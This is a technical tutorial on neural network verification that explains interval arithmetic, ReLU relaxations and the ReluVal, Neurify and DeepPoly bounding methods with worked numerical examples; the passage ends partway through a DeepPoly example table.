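# Symbolic Intervals and Back-Substitution in Neural Network Verification: ReluVal, Neurify and DeepPoly

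## The question a verifier answers and the terms it needs

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. The statement must be written as a formula, and many properties can't be. As Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what it takes to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a classifier does it correctly. People verify narrower properties, such as that a slightly darker photograph keeps its label, or that a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right when an intruder comes from the left.

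ReluVal, Neurify and DeepPoly prove properties of neural networks by putting linear bounds on each neuron. ReluVal and Neurify carry those bounds forward from the input, while DeepPoly writes them in terms of earlier neurons and substitutes backwards. The ideas below are common to all three.

### The network and the property

A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer does two things. An affine step multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, and an activation function then acts on each entry separately. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). In notation close to that of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer k computes

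zₖ = ReLU(Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where z₀ is the input. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced DeepPoly, split every neuron into an affine node and a ReLU node, each with its own variable. That convention makes the bookkeeping easier, and "neuron" can mean either kind of node from here on.

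A network small enough to check by hand appears in Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a recent monograph on the field. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, o₀ and o₁:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄)
- o₀ = x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 and o₁ = 2x₅ − x₆ − 1

The larger output decides the class. At the point (0.3, 0.4) the outputs are 1.2 and 0.4, so the network picks class 0.

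Now let each input move by up to 0.3 in either direction. The *input region*, the set of inputs for which the property has to hold, is then the box with x₁ in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.7]. Because this box has the same width in every direction, it is an L∞ ball of radius 0.3. The widths can also differ. The ReluVal paper, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), gives each input its own range, for instance 0 to 500 mph for an intruding aircraft's speed.

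*Local robustness* is the property that the network assigns the same, correct class to the whole region. Write fᵢ(x) for the output that belongs to the correct class i. Then the property is

fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) > 0 for every other class j and every x in the input region.

With K classes there are K − 1 differences, and each one has to stay positive. A verifier can prove this by finding a positive lower bound for each difference, without computing its exact minimum. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses certified lower bounds in place of exact minima. The property is local, so a proof for the region around one image establishes nothing about the region around another.

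### Why a verifier over-approximates

Testing a network on every possible input is infeasible. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Real pixels can take more than two values, but even with only two, Singh and colleagues note, there would be 2^784 images to run, or about 10^236.

A cleverer method enumerates the patterns of which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (returning zero). Each pattern reduces the whole network to one affine function, which is easy to analyse, but n ReLUs allow up to 2^n patterns. Verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

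The verifier settles for an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on the input region and usually some that it can't. If the property holds on this whole set, it holds for the network. If it fails somewhere in the set, the failure may come from a real input, or it may lie in a *spurious region*, a part of the over-approximation that no real input reaches. So an over-approximation can prove a property but can't refute one. Refuting it takes an actual input from the region on which the network gives the wrong answer. Program analysis has long had the same problem, known as false alarms, which the introductory page *Abstract Interpretation* traces to incomplete abstractions.

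Two words sort verifiers by what their answers are worth:

- A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false.
- A verifier is *complete* if it always decides the property, given enough time.

A verifier must be sound, because an unsound proof gives no more assurance than a test. Whether it is also complete depends on how much computation is available. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" for a true property, and over-approximating methods are all incomplete when run once without refinement. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, an incomplete solver may also return "violated" merely because its over-approximation extends outside the allowed set. A "violated" result without a concrete counterexample therefore means "unknown".

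### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The cheapest over-approximation stores two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper *concrete bound*, which the neuron's value cannot pass anywhere in the input region. Interval arithmetic computes them layer by layer. Through an affine step, a positive weight takes the lower bound of its input to the new lower bound, and a negative weight swaps the two ends:

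lower bound of Σ wᵢxᵢ + b = Σ (wᵢlᵢ where wᵢ ≥ 0, wᵢuᵢ where wᵢ < 0) + b,

and the upper bound is the same with l and u exchanged. Through a ReLU the rule is simpler still. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

On the small network this gives the following intervals. The last column shows the true ranges, which are easy to work out by hand at this size.

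| Neuron | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ = x₁ + x₂ | [0.1, 1.3] | [0.1, 1.3] |
| x₄ = x₁ − x₂ | [−0.7, 0.5] | [−0.7, 0.5] |
| x₅ = max(0, x₃) | [0.1, 1.3] | [0.1, 1.3] |
| x₆ = max(0, x₄) | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| o₀ = x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 | [0.6, 2.3] | [0.6, 1.8] |
| o₁ = 2x₅ − x₆ − 1 | [−1.3, 1.6] | [−0.8, 1.6] |

The intervals are exact up to the last layer, where they become too wide. For o₀ to reach 2.3, x₅ would have to be 1.3 and x₆ would have to be 0.5 at the same time, but the first requires x₂ = 0.7 and the second requires x₂ = 0.1. Interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons depend on x₂, so it combines their extremes as if they were independent.

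This is the *dependency problem*, and Wang and colleagues show it on an even smaller case. Take f(x) = 2x − x with x in [0, 1]. One neuron computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output adds them. The function is just x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic sees [0, 2] and [0, 1] and subtracts:

[0, 2] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

The lower end, −1, comes from taking x = 0 in one neuron and x = 1 in the other. After a single addition, the computed interval is already three times as wide as the real one. In a deep network, each layer's excess width carries into the next layer's input, and Liu and colleagues warn that the excess grows quickly with the number of layers.

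Back to the robustness question. A verifier that compares the two output intervals finds that o₀ might be as low as 0.6 and o₁ as high as 1.6, so it can't conclude that o₀ > o₁. Better intervals wouldn't help: even the true ranges overlap. Yet the property is true, and the difference o₀ − o₁ never drops below 0.2 in the region. (On a smaller region the crude comparison does work. At radius 0.13, o₀ stays above 0.93 and o₁ below 0.93.)

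What rescues the proof is doing the algebra before putting in the numbers. Substitute the definitions of the two outputs into the difference:

o₀ − o₁ = (x₅ + x₆ + 0.5) − (2x₅ − x₆ − 1) = −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5.

With x₅ at most 1.3 and x₆ at least 0, this expression is at least 0.2, so the same intervals that failed before now prove the property. This is why robustness is best posed as a bound on a difference. Symbolic methods extend this approach from one layer to the whole network, keeping expressions symbolic for as long as they can so that terms cancel.

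Intervals are still useful. They take so little computation that, according to the monograph by Singh and colleagues, many verifiers run them first to handle the easy properties.

### Abstract interpretation

Interval arithmetic is the simplest instance of *abstract interpretation*, a general scheme that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs. The designer of an analysis picks a kind of finite description, the *abstract element*, to represent a possibly infinite set of points. For intervals, the description is a list of lower and upper bounds, and the set is a box. For each operation in the network, the designer also supplies an *abstract transformer*, a rule that turns a description of the operation's inputs into a description of its outputs. Let γ(D) be the set of points that a description D represents, F the real operation and T its transformer. The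 transformer is sound if F(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T(D)) for every D, meaning that the new description covers everything the operation can produce from the points in γ(D). Sound transformers stay sound when chained, so the designer can prove each rule once and then apply the rules in sequence through a network of any depth. A richer kind of description usually gives more *precision*, meaning tighter bounds and more properties proved, and takes more computation.

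### The triangle relaxation of a ReLU

Any description that can store linear expressions can represent affine steps exactly, because substituting one linear expression into another gives a third. Such a description loses precision at the ReLU. For a ReLU with input x and output y, the amount lost depends on the concrete bounds l and u of x.

If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is on throughout the region and y = x. If u ≤ 0, it is off throughout and y = 0. In either case the ReLU is *stable*, and the analysis treats it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the bounds allow both signs and the ReLU is *unstable*. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) also uses "unstable", while Liu and colleagues call such neurons "undetermined". Their term is useful because the uncertainty may come from the bounds. A neuron whose input is always positive still counts as unstable if the computed lower bound is loose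 enough to fall below zero.

For an unstable ReLU, the graph of y against x is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises diagonally to (u, u), so no single linear equation describes it. A *relaxation* replaces the graph with linear inequalities that every point on it satisfies, and three are enough.

Two come straight from the definition. Since y is the maximum of 0 and x, it can't be smaller than either:

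y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x.

The third caps y from above. Draw the straight line between the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Its slope is u/(u − l), so the candidate is

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The graph never rises above this line for x between l and u. When x is between l and 0, y is 0, and the right-hand side is at least 0 because x ≥ l. When x is between 0 and u, y is x, and subtracting it from the right-hand side leaves −l(u − x)/(u − l), which can't be negative because l is negative and x ≤ u.

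The three inequalities define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the triangle, and no linear constraints on x and y alone can be tighter. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) gave this relaxation early on, in a solver that combined it with a search over which ReLUs are on.

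In the small network, x₄ has bounds −0.7 and 0.5, so x₆ is the only unstable ReLU. Its upper constraint is x₆ ≤ (5/12)(x₄ + 0.7). At x₄ = 0 the true output is 0, the triangle allows values up to about 0.29, and interval arithmetic allows values up to 0.5. At x₄ = −0.7 the triangle allows only 0, while interval arithmetic still allows values up to 0.5. In the plane of x₄ and x₆, the triangle has area 0.175 and the interval rectangle has area 0.6. More importantly, the triangle expresses the output's upper bound in terms of the input, which lets terms cancel in later layers.

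The triangle treats each neuron separately. Liu and colleagues point out that this drops the dependencies between neurons, so the triangle is no longer the tightest convex relaxation once a layer has several of them. Its tightness also depends on l and u. The area of the triangle is −lu/2, so doubling both l and u quadruples it. Loose bounds can also make stable neurons appear unstable, so that they need relaxing too. Ehlers took the first values of l and u from interval arithmetic, which suffers from the dependency problem. ReluVal gets tighter bounds by storing a linear expression in the inputs for each neuron.

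## Carrying symbolic intervals forward, as ReluVal and Neurify do

For every neuron, ReluVal stores two linear expressions in the network's inputs, a symbolic lower bound L and a symbolic upper bound U. The neuron's value lies between L and U everywhere in the input region, and the pair [L, U] is called a *symbolic interval*. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduces Neurify as a successor to ReluVal. Neurify also stores a symbolic interval for every neuron but has a different rule for unstable ReLUs.

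### One pass through the network

The analysis runs from the input to the output, in the same order as an ordinary evaluation of the network.

1. Give each input variable itself as both bounds, so that L = U = x₁ for the first input.
2. At an affine step, split the weight matrix W into its positive entries W₊ and its negative entries W₋, then compute L′ = W₊L + W₋U + b and U′ = W₊U + W₋L + b.
3. *Concretize* the results, which means replacing a symbolic bound by its smallest or largest value over the input region. This gives the concrete bounds l = min L′ and u = max U′.
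4. Use l and u to decide whether the ReLU is stable, and pass on the two expressions in a form that is valid for its output.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer. The last layer has no ReLU, so the pass ends there after step 3.

The swap in step 2 is the same one that interval arithmetic makes for negative weights.

Concretizing over a box takes one line of arithmetic. If the box has centre m and half-widths r, the expression a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + c ranges over

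(Σ aᵢmᵢ + c) ± Σ |aᵢ|rᵢ.

Neurify also accepts input regions defined by general linear inequalities. Liu and colleagues note that it must instead solve a small linear program for each concrete bound over these regions.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the pass with a toy network that steers an aircraft. The inputs are the distance x to an intruder, in [4, 6], and its angle of approach y, in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, each followed by a ReLU. The output is the steering angle, computed as the first ReLU's value minus the second's. The property to verify is that this angle stays below 20.

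Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron in [11, 27] and the second in [5, 11]. It then puts the output in [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the property because of the dependency problem.

The symbolic pass finds the same concrete bounds for the hidden neurons. For 2x + 3y, the centre (5, 3) gives 19 and the half-widths (1, 2) give 2·1 + 3·2 = 8, hence [11, 27] again. But it only uses those numbers to see that both ReLUs are on throughout the region, and passes the expressions on unchanged. At the output,

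(2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y,

which lies between 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 + 10 = 16. The interval [6, 16] is exact, and it proves the property.

This example is easy because every ReLU is stable. As long as that holds, L and U are the same expression for every neuron, and the analysis multiplies out the affine function that the network computes on the region. L and U first differ at an unstable ReLU.

### ReluVal's rule for an unstable ReLU

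When l < 0 < u, ReluVal replaces the lower expression by 0, which is always valid because a ReLU never returns a negative number. ReluVal keeps the upper expression U if the smallest value of U over the region is at least 0, and otherwise replaces it by the constant u.

The condition follows from what an upper bound has to do. Write z for the ReLU's input. Since z ≤ U and the ReLU never decreases,

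ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(U) = max(0, U).

U is still an upper bound after the ReLU exactly when it is never negative on the region. In that case max(0, U) equals U. At any point where U is negative, the ReLU returns at least 0, which is greater than U. The test therefore has to use the minimum of the upper expression. Its maximum, u, is positive for every unstable neuron, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

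The ReluVal paper's prose and pseudocode disagree on when to keep the upper expression. In the prose, Wang and colleagues keep it if its largest value is positive and set it to 0 otherwise. For example, they give ReLU(6x + 1), with x in [−1, 1], the symbolic interval [0, 6x + 1]. At x = −1 this upper bound is −5, but the ReLU returns 0. Changing the prose rule to test the smallest value would not fix it, since the upper bound would then become 0 for a neuron that reaches 7. The pseudocode correctly tests the smallest value of the upper expression and, if that isn't positive, substitutes the concrete upper bound, which is 7 in this case. The formula that Liu and colleagues give for ReluVal agrees with the pseudocode except when the minimum is exactly 0, where either choice is valid. Anyone reimplementing ReluVal should follow the pseudocode or the formula.

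In the first layer that contains an unstable ReLU, ReluVal can never keep the upper expression of an unstable neuron, because L and U are still identical there and the minimum of U is l, which is negative. It can sometimes keep the upper expression in later layers, once L and U differ. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(y − h), where y is in [0.2, 1] and h is an earlier neuron that the analysis has already reduced to [0, 1]. The lower expression is y − 1, which has a minimum of −0.8, and the upper expression is y. The neuron is unstable, but ReluVal can keep y as its upper bound because y is never below 0.2.

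Otherwise, a concretized neuron has no input variables left in it, and so nothing to cancel against in later layers. A one-input example shows the cost. Let x be in [−2, 1] and let the output be ReLU(x) − x. (An ordinary feedforward network can compute this. A second neuron computes ReLU(x + 2), which is always on, and the output subtracts it and adds 2.) The true range is [0, 2], since the function equals −x for negative x and 0 for the rest. ReluVal finds l = −2 and u = 1, replaces the ReLU's output by [0, 1], and bounds the difference by

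0 − x ≥ −1 and 1 − x ≤ 3.

The result is [−1, 3], twice as wide as the true range. Plain interval arithmetic gives the same interval, so symbolic intervals don't improve the bounds on this function.

### Neurify's symbolic linear relaxation

Neurify keeps the input variables in play by replacing the unstable ReLU with two sloping lines, a step that Wang and colleagues call *symbolic linear relaxation*. In the simplest case the ReLU's input is a single expression Eq with concrete bounds l < 0 < u. The output then gets the bounds

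(u/(u − l))·Eq ≤ ReLU(Eq) ≤ (u/(u − l))·(Eq − l).

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line is parallel to it and passes through the origin. It is a valid lower bound because its slope, u/(u − l), is between 0 and 1, so the line is below Eq when Eq is positive and below 0 when Eq is negative.

On ReLU(x) − x with x in [−2, 1], the slope is 1/3. The bounds on the ReLU are x/3 and (x + 2)/3, and subtracting x gives

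x/3 − x = −2x/3, which is at least −2/3, and (x + 2)/3 − x = (2 − 2x)/3, which is at most 2.

So Neurify returns [−2/3, 2]. The upper end is now exact, and the excess width has dropped from 2 to 2/3.

The error of each line is easy to find. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at Eq = 0, where its height is −lu/(u − l) and the true output is 0. The lower line touches the ReLU at 0 and is furthest away at the two ends of the range. At Eq = l it has the value lu/(u − l), which is below 0 by the same amount, and at Eq = u it falls short of u by

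u − u²/(u − l) = −lu/(u − l).

Neurify's worst error in the example is 2/3, which equals the error in the final lower bound. ReluVal's constant upper bound can be wrong by as much as u, which is always more than Neurify's worst error. For instance, when l = −u, Neurify's worst error is u/2.

No straight line has a smaller worst-case error. An upper line with height m at Eq = 0 and slope k has to reach u at the right end and can't be negative at the left end, so u ≤ ku + m and 0 ≤ kl + m. Multiplying the first inequality by −l and the second by u, then adding them, cancels the terms in k and leaves m(u − l) ≥ −lu. A similar argument covers the lower line. Minimizing the worst error at one neuron doesn't guarantee the best bound on the network's output, because later layers may depend much more on one part of the neuron's range than another.

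#### Treating the two expressions separately

After the first unstable layer, L and U are different expressions with different ranges. Neurify concretizes each expression at both ends and relaxes it over its own range, which gives tighter lines than relaxing both over the range from the smallest value of L to the largest value of U. This is sound because the ReLU never decreases. If L ≤ z ≤ U, then ReLU(L) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(U), so a line below ReLU(L) and another above ReLU(U) also bound ReLU(z).

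| Range of the expression | Lower expression L becomes | Upper expression U becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | L | U |
| Never positive | 0 | 0 |
| From a < 0 to b > 0 | (b/(b − a))·L | (b/(b − a))·(U − a) |

Suppose the lower expression L ranges over [−3, 1] and the upper expression U over [−1, 2]. A shared relaxation would use the bounds −3 and 2, with a worst error of 6/5 on each side. Separate relaxations have worst errors of 3/4 for L and 2/3 for U.

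Terms in the relaxed expressions can still cancel in later layers. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) gives an example in which two neurons have the upper expressions ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 and ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The next neuron adds them and subtracts ½. The x₂ terms cancel, so its upper expression is x₁ + 3/2, which is at most 5/2. Adding the two neurons' concrete maxima, 2 and 2, and subtracting ½ would give 7/2. Neurify's rule produces these upper expressions for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose sum minus ½ has a true maximum of 3/2. Cancellation therefore removes half of the excess over the true maximum, and the other half is relaxation error.

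### Where Neurify is looser than ReluVal

Neurify's bounds can extend outside ReluVal's, as Liu and colleagues point out, because of Neurify's lower line, (u/(u − l))·Eq. This line is negative whenever Eq is negative, although a ReLU's output can't be. For ReLU(x) alone, with x in [−2, 1], ReluVal returns the exact range [0, 1] and Neurify returns [−2/3, 1].

Whether this hurts depends on the weights that follow. If we change the earlier example from ReLU(x) − x to ReLU(x) + x, the true range is [−2, 2]. ReluVal's bounds are x and 1 + x, which concretize to exactly [−2, 2]. Neurify's lower bound is x/3 + x = 4x/3, which goes down to −8/3, and its upper end is again 2. The sloping lower line offset part of −x in the earlier example, but here it adds to x, so a flat line at 0 would give a tighter bound.

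The same thing happens on the small two-input network from the previous section, where the only unstable neuron is x₆ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its slope is 5/12, and the two methods give these bounds for the outputs:

| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | ReluVal's rule | Neurify's rule | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o₀ | [0.6, 2.3] | [0.6, 2.3] | [0.558, 2.05] | [0.6, 1.8] |
| o₁ | [−1.3, 1.6] | [−1.3, 1.6] | [−1.05, 1.642] | [−0.8, 1.6] |
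| Lower bound on o₀ − o₁ | −1 | 0.2 | 0.117 | 0.2 |

Neurify's bounds are tighter than ReluVal's at the upper end of o₀ and the lower end of o₁, and slightly looser at the other two ends. Its bound on the difference, which decides robustness, is positive but weaker than ReluVal's. The upper bound on o₁ is looser because x₆ enters o₁ with a negative weight, so the swap in step 2 carries the error from x₆'s loose lower line into that bound.

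Wang and colleagues prove that ReluVal's bounds are never wider than those of interval arithmetic. The table shows that Neurify has no such guarantee. Running an interval pass alongside Neurify and intersecting the two sets of bounds provides one, with very little extra computation. The intersection still contains every value that can actually occur, because both sets do.

The two symbolic methods get a positive number in the last row only if the verifier subtracts U for o₁ from L for o₀ before concretizing. The version of ReluVal that Liu and colleagues describe turns each output into a concrete interval and compares the resulting box with the allowed set. That comparison fails on this network, as it did for plain intervals, unless the user adds o₀ − o₁ as an extra output neuron. Neurify keeps the output expressions symbolic and uses a linear solver to check whether the lower expression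 for the correct class can fall below the upper expression for another.

### How much tighter the bounds are in practice

The two papers report three measurements against different baselines. For ReluVal, Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals reduce the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with naive interval arithmetic. Here "error" means the part of the estimated range that the network can't produce. They give the figure in their introduction without breaking it down by network or size of input region, so it is hard to know which other cases it would apply to. In their evaluation, they also report that symbolic intervals cut the average depth of splitting by 49.28% when the analysis has to split the input region into smaller boxes.

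Wang and colleagues report that Neurify's symbolic linear relaxation removes, on average, 59.64% more overestimation error than ReluVal's symbolic interval analysis.

The third measurement is the most transparent because its absolute numbers are available. It compares Neurify's relaxation with naive interval arithmetic on three fully connected MNIST classifiers, each with two hidden layers. The widths are averages over 100 random images, each with L∞ radii of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 25.

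| Hidden layers | Average width, interval arithmetic | Average width, Neurify's relaxation | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 neurons | 111.87 | 52.22 | 53% |
| 50 and 50 neurons | 230.27 | 101.72 | 56% |
| 512 and 512 neurons | 1271.19 | 624.27 | 51% |

The Neurify paper lists the improvements as 114.23%, 126.38% and 103.63%. Each is the old width divided by the new width, minus 1, so a 100% improvement means the width has halved.

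Multiplying the first two figures may not give Neurify's remaining error, because a width includes the true range as well as the error, and the two percentages may come from different networks and input regions. If ReluVal leaves about 14% of the naive error and Neurify removes 60% of that, about 6% remains. For this to hold on the smallest MNIST network, the true output ranges would have to average about 49, nearly all of Neurify's 52.22. The table doesn't list the true widths, so it neither supports this nor rules it out. I'd trust the plainer reading, that Neurify's relaxation roughly halves the output ranges on shallow MNIST networks.

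 The averages also mix five radii, and the largest regions, which have the widest outputs, weigh most in them.

Halving the widths also leads to more proofs. When Wang and colleagues put the new relaxation into ReluVal and left its splitting procedure unchanged, ReluVal settled 15% more cases on average on the same three networks.

### Hidden neurons that fail to cancel

A forward pass records how each neuron depends on the inputs, but not how it depends on other neurons. Kern and colleagues identify this as the remaining form of the dependency problem. Each input variable occurs once in a symbolic bound, so it can't take two values at once. But the calculation can still use a hidden neuron's lower bound in one place and its upper bound in another.

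To see it happen, let h = ReLU(x) with x in [−2, 1], and let two neurons in the next layer both compute ReLU(h + 1). The output subtracts one from the other, so it is always 0. Neurify's bounds for each of the two neurons are x/3 + 1 and (x + 2)/3 + 1. Both neurons are stable, since x/3 + 1 is at least 1/3, so this layer adds no relaxation error. But the output's lower bound takes the lower expression of the first neuron and the upper expression of the second:

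(x/3 + 1) − ((x + 2)/3 + 1) = −2/3.

The upper bound is 2/3 by symmetry. The x terms have cancelled, but the analysis still can't prove that the output is 0 because the expressions no longer contain h.

One fix is to keep h as a *fresh variable*. The analysis stores the symbolic bounds of h for later and passes on [h, h], as if h were another input, so the output is (h + 1) − (h + 1) = 0. Kern and colleagues take this technique from NeuroDiff, a tool for checking whether two networks are equivalent, and combine it with Neurify's separate relaxations in a solver called DPNeurifyFV. Each fresh variable lengthens every later expression, and one introduced in a deep layer hides the earlier variables it depends on, so they have less chance to cancel. The solver therefore limits the number of fresh variables and gives priority to neurons with large concrete ranges.

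DeepPoly's backward substitution avoids the problem because h cancels before DeepPoly substitutes the bounds on h. But DeepPoly can't use Neurify's separate relaxations. It bounds a ReLU in terms of its input z, and those bounds have to hold over the whole concrete range of z, whereas Neurify can relax L and U over their own, narrower ranges.

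## Building DeepPoly bounds and substituting back to the input

DeepPoly bounds each neuron in terms of the layer before it, and substitutes back to the input only to compute a numerical bound. Unlike ReluVal and Neurify, it keeps hidden neurons in its expressions, where they can still cancel. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) call it one of the most widely used certifiers (verifiers).

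### What DeepPoly stores

DeepPoly numbers the variables of its affine and ReLU nodes so that each depends only on earlier ones. For the variable xᵢ, the abstract element holds four things:

- a symbolic lower bound Lᵢ and a symbolic upper bound Uᵢ, which are linear expressions in variables with an index below i
- a concrete lower bound lᵢ and a concrete upper bound uᵢ

The abstract element a represents the set

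γ(a) = {x : Lᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ(x) for every i},

where a point x assigns a value to every neuron at once. The concrete bounds don't appear in this definition. They have to satisfy an *invariant* instead: every point of γ(a) must lie in the box formed by the intervals [lᵢ, uᵢ].

The ReLU rule depends on this invariant because it uses l and u to choose its two lines, which bound the ReLU only when its input is between l and u. If γ(a) contained a point where the input was outside that interval, the new bounds could exclude the ReLU's value at that point.

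The invariant also limits which concrete bounds DeepPoly can store. If a ReLU has input x in [−0.7, 0.5] and the analysis has chosen the lower bound y ≥ x for its output y, DeepPoly stores −0.7 as the concrete lower bound of y, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. The symbolic bounds allow y = −0.7 at x = −0.7, and storing 0 would leave that point outside the box. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) defines the set differently, requiring each point to satisfy the concrete bounds as well as the symbolic ones. Under that definition the invariant holds automatically, and storing 0 is fine. Anyone mixing code from two implementations should check which definition each one follows.

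### The rule for each kind of neuron

For an affine neuron xᵢ = v + Σ wⱼxⱼ, DeepPoly uses v + Σ wⱼxⱼ as both the symbolic lower bound Lᵢ and the symbolic upper bound Uᵢ, so these bounds add no approximation error. It computes the neuron's concrete bounds by back-substitution.

For a ReLU with input x and concrete input bounds l and u, the abstract transformer looks up one of three cases:

| Input bounds | Symbolic lower | Symbolic upper | Concrete bounds |
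|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | x | x | [l, u] |
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |
| l < 0 < u | λx | u(x − l)/(u − l) | [λl, u] |

The upper line in the last row is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line's slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The 2019 version of DeepPoly uses 0 or 1, whichever gives the relaxation the smaller area.

A max-pool neuron returns the largest of several inputs. If one input's concrete lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, the output equals that input. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the highest concrete lower bound as the symbolic lower bound, and the largest concrete upper bound as a constant upper bound. DeepPoly also bounds the S-shaped activations sigmoid and tanh, again with one line below the curve and one above.

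#### Why each neuron has only one lower bound

The triangle has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. DeepPoly could in principle keep both, but the number of lower bounds would then multiply at the next affine neuron. If that neuron adds two unstable ReLUs with inputs x₃ and x₄, each ReLU has two lower bounds, so the sum has four: 0, x₃, x₄ and x₃ + x₄.

In general, an affine neuron with p positive and n negative coefficients would get up to 2^p lower bounds and 2^n upper bounds, because a negative coefficient turns a lower bound into an upper one. With 50 positive coefficients, one neuron could have about 10^15 lower bounds after one layer. Singh and colleagues avoid this growth by storing a single lower bound λx, which is a weighted average of the two edges and so is valid wherever both are. The abstract element then has two symbolic bounds per neuron, however deep the network is.

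### The back-substitution rule

To compute a concrete lower bound for xᵢ, start with the expression Lᵢ and replace each variable in it by one of that variable's own symbolic bounds. As in interval arithmetic, a positive coefficient takes the lower bound and a negative one takes the upper bound. If the current expression is v + Σ wⱼxⱼ, the next one is

v + Σ (max(0, wⱼ)·Lⱼ + min(0, wⱼ)·Uⱼ).

After each replacement, DeepPoly combines the terms that contain the same variable, then repeats the process. The highest variable index in the expression falls every round, so the process must stop. The input variables have constants as their symbolic bounds, so the last round leaves a single number, which is lᵢ. DeepPoly computes uᵢ the same way, but starts with Uᵢ and swaps L and U in the replacement rule.

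Implementations do this for a whole layer at once. The coefficients of the current expression form a row vector a. Going back through an affine layer with weights W replaces a with aW, regardless of the signs of the entries. Going back through a ReLU layer multiplies each entry by the slope of the neuron's lower or upper bounding line, depending on the entry's sign. The constants accumulate separately. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues write the complete pass as a chain of such matrix products from output to input.

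### A complete example

The DeepPoly paper works through a network with two inputs and two outputs:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄)
- x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and x₈ = x₅ − x₆
- x₉ = max(0, x₇) and x₁₀ = max(0, x₈)
- x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and x₁₂ = x₁₀

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the property is that x₁₁ > x₁₂ throughout this region.

The neurons x₃ and x₄ both lie in [−2, 2], so both of the first ReLUs are unstable. The paper uses λ = 0 for them. The upper line has slope 2/4, which gives

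0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1.

Now bound x₇ from above. The quick way is to add the concrete upper bounds of x₅ and x₆, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. Back-substitution goes further:

x₇ = x₅ + x₆
≤ 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2
= 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2
= x₁ + 2
≤ 3.

The improvement comes entirely from the last substitution, where x₂ cancels. If the analysis stopped one step earlier and used the concrete bounds of x₃ and x₄, it would get 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 again.

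For x₈ = x₅ − x₆ the signs differ. The lower bound takes the lower bound of x₅, which is 0, and the upper bound of x₆:

x₈ ≥ −0.5x₄ − 1 = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1 ≥ −2.

The upper bound takes 0 for x₆ and gives x₈ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 ≤ 2.

Since x₇ is at least 0, its ReLU is stable and x₉ = x₇. The other ReLU is unstable, with the same interval [−2, 2] as before, so 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1. That leaves the outputs. The upper bound for x₁₁ passes through every layer:

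x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1
≤ x₇ + 0.5x₈ + 2
= 1.5x₅ + 0.5x₆ + 2
≤ 0.75x₃ + 0.25x₄ + 4
= x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4
≤ 5.5.

Here is the finished abstract element, with true ranges worked out by hand. (The paper's own figure misprints the upper bound of x₁₂ as "x₁₁ ≤ x₁₀".)

| Neuron | Symbolic lower | Symbolic upper | Concrete bounds | True range |
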